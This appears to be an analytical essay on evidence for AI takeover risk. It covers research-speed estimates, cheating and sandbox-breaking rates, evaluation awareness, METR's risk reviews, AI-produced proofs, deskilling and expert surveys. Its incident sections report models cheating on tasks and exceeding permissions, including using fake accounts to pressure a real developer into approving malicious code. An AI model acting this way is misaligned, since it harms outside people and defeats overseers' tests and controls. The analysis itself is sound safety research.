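Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, tripling the output without extra experiments requires 3² = 9 times as much work. Cotra allows for methods improving two to three times as fast, which requires work to be done four to nine times as fast. Cotra then raises this to about ten times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

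In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them about twelve times faster, which is close to Cotra's figure. But METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The calculation is also sensitive to its assumptions. If researchers' work had a weight of one third instead of one half, the same reasoning would give a speed-up of 8 to 27 times before allowing for harder ideas.

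All of this concerns tasks whose answers someone can check. METR's later update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), says in its full title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

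Choosing which experiment to run is open-ended work, so this weakness could slow the feedback that the takeover scenarios rely on. It is unclear how long it will last, or how much it matters when a researcher with good judgement can direct hundreds of fast assistants.

### Cheating and unauthorised actions in tests

Some tests measure how models behave rather than what they can do. In early December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a comparison of how often AI agents cheat on tasks. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

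The highest rate of cheating is almost eighty times the lowest, so no single rate describes AI models in general. The three lowest rates belong to some of the most capable models on the market, which is encouraging because it suggests that cheating doesn't simply increase with capability. However, a low rate of detected cheating could mean either that a model cheats less or that it cheats more subtly, and Rogero found that more capable models do cheat in more sophisticated ways.

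Other tests measure how often models exceed their permissions. A sandbox is an isolated environment in which a model can act without affecting anything outside. Anthropic deliberately weakened one and recorded how often its models used credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 did this in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and the new Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

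A twelvefold fall from one Mythos model to the next may mean that training worked. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which, according to Anthropic, makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, disagree on a similar question about a different set of tests. According to the article, both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they differ on whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they noticed the evaluation.

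### Incidents that reached the outside world

Those tests followed an incident in an evaluation by AISI, which had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. Internet access was deliberately switched on, and the usual safeguards against cyber misuse were switched off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions that went beyond the evaluation and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Bot Mutiny reports that AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

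Anthropic has also found four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts how Anthropic told Congress in a letter that these were human mistakes that reveal little about the models' aims, then later retreated from that view. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached real systems, but not whether they should have noticed that the systems were real and stopped. The UK incident is harder to blame on a misconfiguration, since AISI had meant the model to have internet access.

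OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. This is the company's most serious known response to an incident. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, the company's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The pause is evidence that a large company can notice such a problem and stop expensive work because of it, but also that containment at one of the leading developers had failed.

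The day before the pause ended, METR's president testified to a Senate subcommittee about AI agents. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) discusses patterns across the industry and an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Could existing systems cause loss of control?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, concluded that existing systems lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. Soon afterwards, METR examined whether agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", in which AI systems run without the knowledge or permission of the people responsible for them. According to a summary by URIBurner (2026), METR found that agents from February and March could plausibly have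 started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it very robust. The assessment did not cover indirect ways AI might undermine human control.

The incidents since then weaken the support for the report's conclusion but do not overturn it. They show that models sometimes exceed their permissions in ways that affect real people, which a reader in February could still have thought happened only in artificial tests. However, each incident would rank as a deviation on the scheme that grades losses of control by severity and persistence, because people discovered what had happened and could still stop the system responsible. This partly reflects selection, since an incident that nobody discovered would not be on the list. But a lasting loss of control over important systems would be hard to overlook, and nobody has reported one.

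### The rule of three

A model that never misbehaves in testing may still have a small chance of doing so. Statisticians have a simple way of calculating how large that chance could be. Suppose that a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each run, and that the runs are independent. The probability that *n* runs are all clean is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

The largest value of *p* that the clean record leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

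*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, n runs without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3/n, with 95% confidence. If all 43 of AISI's runs had been clean, they would have ruled out only rates above about 7%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean runs. The rule gives an upper limit, not a best guess. For the same 30,000 clean runs, Laplace's rule would give a 1 in 30,002 chance that the next run fails.

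If each run took an hour, thirty thousand runs would take over three years one after another, although a tester with enough computers could do many at once. Outside evaluators often have little time. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before its release, used five tasks to test its capabilities, and did not try to assess its alignment.

The runs must also be independent and representative of real use, which is harder to achieve than the required number of runs. A tester could reach 30,000 by repeating each of 25 scenarios 1,200 times. If all the runs were clean, they would be excellent evidence about those 25 scenarios but might reveal very little about a twenty-sixth. Real users will put a model in situations that no tester thought of, and every copy of the model may react to such a situation in the same way.

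### From a test rate to a probability of catastrophe

Suppose that a tester does know the rate of misbehaviour precisely. Let *N* be the number of occasions in real use that resemble the test, and let *s* be the chance that one instance of misbehaviour leads to a catastrophe. If the occasions are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − *ps*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

A test measures only *p*. If the 3.1% from the sandbox test applied to a billion similar occasions, the probability of catastrophe would be about 0.003% if *s* were one in a trillion, and about 27% if *s* were one in a hundred million. The other numbers in a hazard model have to come from somewhere else.

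Even past exposures are hard to count. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which it believed Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents. It later discovered that this search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a wider search of about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The table shows these figures alongside AISI's results.

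| Runs counted | Number of runs | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's evaluation of Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 1 in 5 |
| Cyber evaluations with possible internet access, first search | About 141,000 | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Anthropic's wider search | About 481 million | 4 | 1 in 120 million |

The rates differ by a factor of about 25 million. Some of the difference is real, because the models, tasks and kinds of failure were not the same, but much of it comes from the choice of denominator. Most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to break into anything, so including them makes the rate look tiny. The reference class problem therefore arises even within a single company's records.

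Severity is harder still to estimate. A model that cheats on a programming task usually just produces a bad program. To take over, a system would have to gain resources, avoid detection and resist people's attempts to stop it, perhaps for months. This has never happened, so there is no data on how often small misbehaviour grows into a takeover. If a system sought influence in the way Christiano fears, it could pass every test and then act once, in which case *p* would not be a constant rate.

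Later models may also behave differently from the ones people have tested. The fall from 39% to 3.1% shows how quickly a rate can change, and the next change could be an increase. One limitation Anthropic lists for its assessment in its August *Risk Report* (2026) is that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. This matters most for superintelligence, which nobody can test yet.

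Models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If the same proportion held in a series of 30,000 clean runs, only 1,200 of them would show how the model behaves when it doesn't consider this possibility. Those runs could rule out only rates above 1 in 400, by the rule of three. Getting 30,000 clean runs without suspicion would take 750,000 runs.

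That calculation treats the suspicious runs as worthless, which is the most pessimistic assumption, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would. But the calculation is optimistic about the other runs, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, but a model that has learned to expect realistic tests might then become suspicious during real work. That suspicion would be useful if it made the model behave well at work too, at least until the model found a way to distinguish tests from real work.

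### Evidence that developers withhold

Developers know more about these risks than they publish. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had greatly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. A private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but still considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

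The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy set a doubling as the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from models available on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold, which serves as an early warning. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

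Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) that it keeps some information private because it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It also says it has begun to give METR access similar to an employee's, so that outsiders can assess what the public cannot see. For the assessment of its research speed, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publication could help other developers go faster. People worried about a race between AI companies might well approve of that reason.

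Under this arrangement, everybody else still has to rely on METR's judgement. METR decided its own methods and conclusions, took no payment from Anthropic and disclosed where redactions mattered. But it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic dropped one planned check, of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. Readers who wanted to estimate the risk independently would have to guess what the missing evidence contained. Even METR and Anthropic's researchers, who saw that evidence, were unsure how to interpret much of it.

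### METR's review of the "low" rating

In its August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). The rating concerns catastrophic harm by a model that has powerful access inside an organisation. Anthropic considers eight ways a model could cause such harm, including by sabotaging safety research, tampering with the training of later models, and running copies of itself where nobody controls them.

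Much of the argument relies on the claim that current models are unlikely to be good at evading the checks Anthropic uses to understand and restrain them. If so, serious misalignment would probably have left signs, and the absence of signs is good evidence that such misalignment is rare. That absence is much less reassuring if models can hide their misbehaviour. Anthropic acknowledges that its models might have stronger covert abilities, or recognise evaluations more often, than it believes.

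In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's reviewers agreed with the rating as their best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

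These two judgements are compatible, because someone can think a risk is probably low while finding the tests too crude to prove it. METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on the February risk report, which rated the risk from automated research "very low". METR agreed with the rating because of evidence from elsewhere, but would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Among other problems with a staff survey that Anthropic cited, METR noted that the sample was small and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

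Jurkovic and colleagues describe the October review as relatively lightweight, based solely on Anthropic's internal report and done before METR had its current, fuller access. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it asked for no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

The reviewers' main reason for agreeing, the models' limited capability, will also weaken as models improve. A low rating based on limited capability has to be justified again for each new model, whereas one based on good alignment might carry over to a more capable model trained in the same way. METR estimated two weeks later that capabilities at Anthropic were growing about twice as fast as before. The August report covered models up to 15 July. By November, Anthropic had a new model, Mythos 5.2, and had rated its risk low as well.

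## Whether AI now speeds or slows human progress

Tests of AI models don't measure what happens to the people who use them, but researchers can study this with existing AI. They can count what scientists produce with AI, and check what doctors and students can still do without it. This evidence is relevant to the mildest sense of "blocked progress", in which people stop extending their own knowledge, regardless of what machines do. Output is the easiest thing to count, but it can grow while people understand less of it and have less say over what anyone works on.

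### The proofs of autumn 2026

The best evidence that AI speeds human progress comes from mathematics. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which describes how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers and had been open since 1859. By his own account, Alpöge had combined two ideas in a simplified setting and steered Claude towards a similar situation in the real problem. Claude then carried the argument into parts of number theory that he had not mastered. An earlier partial result on the same subject was an unintended by-product of a request to Claude. Anthropic reported that Claude offered to write up that result and recommended that a number theorist check it, and that Alpöge and a colleague then examined the work.

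Alpöge published the November proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The proof is 17 million lines long, which Williams thinks is probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the checking programs found no errors and that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

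In the next case people did less. Take a square table of numbers with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row. Its determinant is *ad* − *bc* and its permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For an *n* × *n* table, both formulas have one term for every way of picking one entry from each row and column, so they quickly become enormous. The determinant has a shortcut, and in 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has none. This is the conjecture VP ≠ VNP. Anthropic released a proof on 23 November, and OpenAI released another later that day. Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent takes at least

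2<sup>*c*(log *n*)<sup>4/3</sup></sup>

additions and multiplications for some positive constant *c*, which eventually exceeds any fixed power of *n*. The best known method takes about 2<sup>*n*</sup>, according to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, so a wide gap remains.

An unreleased Claude model found Anthropic's proof that VP ≠ VNP, wrote the 70-page paper and produced the Lean version. Faisal's *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (2026) reports that the company's researchers helped with the presentation and that no mathematician had worked through the argument when it came out. But people had supplied the question and many of the tools. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) traces the proof to a variant of a method by Volker Strassen and to diagonalisation, one of the oldest techniques in the field.

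Also on 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song settled how fast a computer can find the cheapest set of links that connects a network (*A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, 2026). Their method takes time proportional to the size of the network and makes no random choices. They wrote that OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Their own work was to verify, simplify and clarify the argument.

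*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a more practical example, a project by Anthropic and its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases it had to repair bugs first. Experts once spent 20 person-years verifying a single operating system kernel, seL4. Claude's proofs cover narrower claims, such as that single-threaded test programs built from one library cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. People chose the project and had spent decades building the libraries' user base and much of the verification machinery, but they did not have to write the 123 sets of proofs.

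### Why the economy shows so little of this

Output per hour worked in American nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years and close to the average since the late 1940s. No one would guess from this figure alone that the most famous problem in mathematics was about to be solved.

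The two facts are easy to reconcile. A theorem adds almost nothing to measured output when it appears, and it may never add much. The old spanning-tree method took time proportional to *n* multiplied by a quantity that stays below five for any network anyone could build, so closing the gap mattered far more to theorists than to telephone companies. Research is also a small part of the economy. Suppose that AI makes 1% of all working hours ten times as productive. The same output then takes

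0.99 + 0.01/10 = 0.991

of the hours it took before, and productivity rises by about 0.9%, once. If the affected share were 20%, the gain would be about 22%. Economy-wide figures therefore depend much more on how many people's work AI changes than on how brilliant it is at any one kind, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect that spread to take decades.

The 2.1% figure cannot show how much AI has contributed, because nobody knows how productivity would have changed without it. A higher figure would not mean that people had kept their influence either. If companies replaced half their staff with machines and produced as much as before, output per hour worked would double. Gradual disempowerment, in which institutions stop needing people, would therefore appear in these statistics as strong productivity growth.

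### Proofs that few people understand

On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely fast algorithms can approximate the best answers to hard problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, could not read the paper without AI help, her husband writes in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She called its central construction "alien craziness" and suspected that a more natural proof might exist. As far as Aaronson could tell that day, almost none of the 372 results had yet been understood by anyone.

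A day is little time to read 372 papers, so the Riemann proof is a better example of how the work of understanding goes. Checking the proof took about a day. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, had cut it from 17 million lines to about 76,000. Explaining it was still under way on 22 November, by which time Rubinstein's guide for human readers, written with three AI systems, had reached 265 pages. The guide derives the hypothesis from a central inequality, but it reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements and proves none of them outright. AI helped with all three tasks, so the same systems that got ahead of human understanding are also helping people catch up.

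How much this matters depends on what one thinks mathematics is for. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and make insight part of the definition of a proof, which excludes the AI results. That seems too strong, because people can use a truth they don't understand. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for prime numbers that was certain to be right only if a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis held. Alpöge and Claude proved that form too, so Miller's test is now certain to be right, whether or not anyone can explain why.

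But they can't easily build on it. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, gives the example of fifth-degree equations. Abel proved that no general formula of the familiar kind solves them. Galois then explained why, using the symmetries of an equation's solutions. His explanation transformed algebra, and mathematicians largely forgot Abel's proof. Klainerman also admits that people can write unreadable proofs unaided. His joint work on the stability of black holes fills more than two thousand pages, and he can think of no more important goal than a shorter, more conceptual version.

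Commentators make opposite predictions about whether people will keep making that effort. In *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Arpan Sadhukhan fears that brilliant results will pile up while fewer people have the motivation or ability to follow them. In *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less* (2026), Campante replies that knowledge is of little use until somebody understands it, so experts who can interpret AI's work may become more valuable even as their expertise degrades. Campante's argument holds only while people are the ones applying the knowledge. If AI systems design the experiments and machines that apply a theorem, an employer may have no reason to pay a person to explain it.

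### Who chooses the questions

Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, objects that asking what will happen to mathematics turns mathematicians into spectators. He would rather they ask what they want to make happen, and so keep deciding which mathematics is worth doing. Klainerman likewise thinks even if AI proved every theorem, people would still have to choose the questions and create the concepts that make the answers illuminating. In his own work, he sets the goals and uses AI to check calculations and test examples.

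The events of the autumn suggest that this influence is shifting, though so far mostly to other people rather than to AI. OpenAI chose when to publish its 372 results, and mathematicians had to drop what they were doing to read them. Tristan Buckmaster, who worked with Alpöge on the equations of fluid flow, has described pressure to release results before there was time to make the proofs readable. A September post on Computational Complexity (2026) observed that researchers now use Lean to claim a theorem before writing it up in a way that explains it. Competition between the few companies that own the strongest provers sets the pace, and this doesn't require a machine to have preferences about mathematics.

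### Narrower research

Mathematics is an extreme case, and the evidence for science in general is older and less dramatic. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers relied on AI methods. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

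Hao and colleagues measured breadth by representing each paper as a point in an abstract space, with papers on similar topics close together, and comparing how far samples of papers spread out. The AI-assisted papers spread out 4.63% less than the others, even though individual researchers' careers benefited. Papers that cited the same AI-assisted work also engaged with one another 22% less, which may mean that researchers were concentrating on popular results without responding to each other's work.

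These scientists were not randomly assigned to use AI, so ambitious or well-funded researchers, who would have published more anyway, may have adopted it sooner. The narrowing could also reflect where machine learning works best. It needs plentiful data, so people already working in data-rich areas had the most reason to use it. Comparing AI papers with other papers also can't show that science as a whole has narrowed, because science includes both. Most of the AI in the data is machine learning that predates agents able to carry out research. Such agents might widen the field if they made neglected questions easy to study, or narrow it faster if everybody asked the same agent for the next promising topic.

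### Skill without the machine

It is hard to notice people losing a skill while they are using a tool that replaces it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a loss at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to mark suspicious growths on the screen during bowel examinations. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They measured the share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

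| Examinations | Number | With an adenoma found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so three months seems a short time for them to lose so much skill.

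The result in the last row is hard to explain by lost skill alone. Trials have generally found that this kind of AI helps doctors detect more adenomas, yet these doctors found fewer with it than they had without it a few months earlier. Perhaps their attention had weakened so much that the AI could not make up for it. But the centres also did 1,382 examinations in the later period, compared with 795 in the earlier one, and doctors miss more when they are hurried. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The study did not follow a group of doctors who never used AI over the same months, which would have helped to separate these explanations. Its results are a good reason to run a trial with such a group, but a weak basis for estimating a general rate of deskilling.

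### Three trials of AI tutors

Experiments on learning avoid some of these problems because they assign the tool at random, but three such trials from 2026 produced conflicting results.

In Sierra Leone, eight weeks of teacher-led use of Google's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, according to Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026). That gain would move a median student to about the 60th percentile and is more than students there typically make in a year. Stronger students gained most. In 18 Tennessee middle schools, the Khan Academy teaching site produced small gains that were about the same with or without an AI tutor (Oreopoulos and Low, *One Click Away*, 2026). At an American university, a comparison of sections of the same course found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations,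 enough to move a median student down to about the 36th percentile (Liu and colleagues, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, 2026).

The Tennessee result is the weakest evidence of how AI affects learning, because students seldom opened the tutor. If one student in ten uses a tool that raises their scores by 0.3 standard deviations, the average for the whole group rises by only 0.03, which a trial could easily miss. The other two results conflict more seriously, but they concern different ages, countries and products. In Sierra Leone, a teacher directed the sessions. University students can more easily let a tutor do the thinking for them. That may be what happened, but a comparison of grades across 30 instructors can't establish the reason.

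Together, the three effects indicate that AI tutoring's effect on learning depends on how people use it, so their average would not describe any classroom. Klainerman's worry about doctoral students fits this pattern. Beginners usually learn research by extending someone else's work, and AI can now do much of that for them, so a student may get the result without the training that used to come from working it out.

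### Models of knowledge collapse

Small losses of skill or breadth might stay small, or they might lead to larger ones. Economists and other modellers have studied the second possibility, which they call "knowledge collapse". Peterson's *AI and the problem of knowledge collapse* (2025) models people who learn about the world either by traditional methods or from a cheaper AI that reproduces common views and leaves out unusual ones. With the model's default settings, a 20% discount on AI leaves public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than no discount does.

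In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) attribute the problem to incentives. When people work something out for themselves, they also add a little to the knowledge everyone shares. An AI that gives good personal advice removes their reason to make the effort, so shared knowledge declines.

A toy version shows why that can be hard to reverse. Let *K* be the stock of shared knowledge, starting at 1. A person who studies gets a benefit of *K* at a cost of 0.3, and a person who relies on AI gets *aK* for free, where *a* is the quality of the AI. Studying is worthwhile only if

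*K*(1 − *a*) > 0.3.

Each year a tenth of the stock, *K*, is lost, but if everyone studies they replace it. When the AI's strength, *a*, is 0.5, people study and *K* stays at 1. If *a* rises to 0.8, everybody stops studying, and their payoff at first rises from 0.7 to 0.8. But *K* then shrinks by 10% a year, and within two years they are worse off than before. After seven years *K* is 0.48, and going back to the weaker AI no longer makes study worthwhile. After twelve years *K* is 0.28, and even abolishing AI wouldn't make study worthwhile, because too little is left to learn from.

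The result of this example depends on numbers chosen to make the point. If AI added to the shared stock, as it did by the hundred in October, *K* might rise even if nobody studied, but it would then measure what machines know rather than what people know. If people enjoyed studying, they would continue without the incentive, as chess players did after computers beat them. The models show what to measure but don't provide the measurements. The most important questions are whether people's effort falls as AI improves and whether AI replaces what that effort used to contribute.

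### Dependence and takeover

These findings are most relevant to gradual disempowerment, which depends on whether people could go back to doing things themselves. The colonoscopy study is flawed, but it matters here because it looked at what doctors could do once the AI was off. A hospital whose doctors have lost the skill can't drop its AI without harming patients, even if its staff are free to do so. Mathematicians are in a better position for now, because they still have the training to read what AI writes. The tutor trials begin to address whether their successors will have it. But dependence doesn't have to mean disempowerment, since people depend completely on electricity and still decide how to use it.

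For an AI takeover, the same data are nearly worthless as evidence, and Bayes' rule shows why. The odds of a takeover after seeing some evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by

P(evidence | takeover coming) / P(evidence | no takeover coming).

A fall in detection rates, a term of poor grades or 2.1% productivity growth is about as likely in a world heading for an AI takeover as in one that is not, so such evidence barely changes the odds of a takeover. None of these figures measures what AI systems aim to do or whether people could stop them.

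The proofs are a partial exception, since they show capability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of extinction by AI, points out that people had for decades named the Riemann hypothesis as the warning sign to watch for. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him arguing that the methods should extend to anything one can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. He adds that a week earlier, forecasters had still expected the proof in 2035. Klainerman sees no sign in the same results that AI can invent new theories or sustain its own improvement, because people supplied the objectives and the concepts. His objection is stronger against the claim that AI can replace all scientific imagination than against Yudkowsky's narrower claim, since much of AI research consists of improving a score that a computer can check.

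Suppose someone thought there was a 10% chance of a takeover before November. If they think the Riemann proof is twice as likely if a takeover is coming than if it isn't, they should raise their estimate to about 18%. If they think it is only 1.1 times as likely, they should raise it to about 11%. Nobody can check that ratio the way they can check the proof, line by line.

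## Surveys of experts

There is no established figure for the probability of an AI takeover, so researchers often survey the people who know the technology best. The median answer was 5% among AI researchers in 2023 and 25% among leaders in AI safety in 2026. These figures are not directly comparable, because the two groups answered different questions and the organisers selected them in different ways.

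### Thousands of AI researchers

The most widely quoted figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. In October 2023, they wrote to people who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 people responded, about 15% of those with working addresses. Most respondents were asked one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random.

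| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

All three questions combine extinction with disempowerment. An answer of 5% could come from someone who expects survivors to live comfortably under machine rule if things go wrong, or from someone who expects no survivors.

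The medians also don't show how widely the researchers disagreed. Using the same data, Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of answers to the first wording ran from 0% to 70%, with a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher than the 5% median because a minority gave very large numbers. Five people who answered 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 63% would have the same median and mean as the 1,321 researchers. The 5% figure is therefore the middle answer in a group that had no common view, and shouldn't be read as a shared estimate.

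Grace and colleagues also asked all respondents to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5% and the mean was 9%. About two-thirds of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave at least 5% to an extremely bad one.

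That 5% assumes such machines are built, a condition people tend to drop when they repeat the figure. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that the machines would be feasible by 2047. Together, the two figures imply about a 2.5% chance of an extremely bad outcome from machines built by then.

### Wording, round numbers and anchors

Losing control of AI systems is one way AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so the event in the second row of the table can't be more likely than the one in the first, but its median was twice as high. Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters made a similar mistake about the invasion of Poland. In both cases, the second wording includes a mechanism.

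But the doubling of the median exaggerates how much the answers differed. People tend to give round numbers, so many answers were exactly 5% or 10%. Under the second wording, four more people in every hundred answered 10% or above, which was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. In groups of this size, part of that difference could be chance.

Wording had a much larger effect on dates. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task, and others when they would be able to do every occupation. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but the combined forecasts gave an even chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The dates also depended on the answer format. When respondents chose a year for a given probability, their forecasts put an even chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, compared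 with 34 years when they chose a probability for a given year.

Numbers that people have just seen can influence their answers too, an effect called anchoring. In an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65, although the wheel obviously had nothing to do with the question.

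Estimates of extinction risk seem especially prone to this effect. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI in different ways. Those who first saw example odds for rare events gave far lower estimates, and the answers differed by a factor of close to a million. People asked for a percentage may think of 1% as very small unless they have just read the odds of a lightning strike.

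Grace and colleagues hope that technical training makes AI researchers less susceptible. They also point out that respondents who had thought more about AI risk, and so had more practice with small probabilities, gave higher estimates than the others, with a median of 9% compared with 5% on the questions about extinction. Neither point shows which format gives better answers. A list of rare events could make estimates too low just as easily as a blank percentage box could make them too high.

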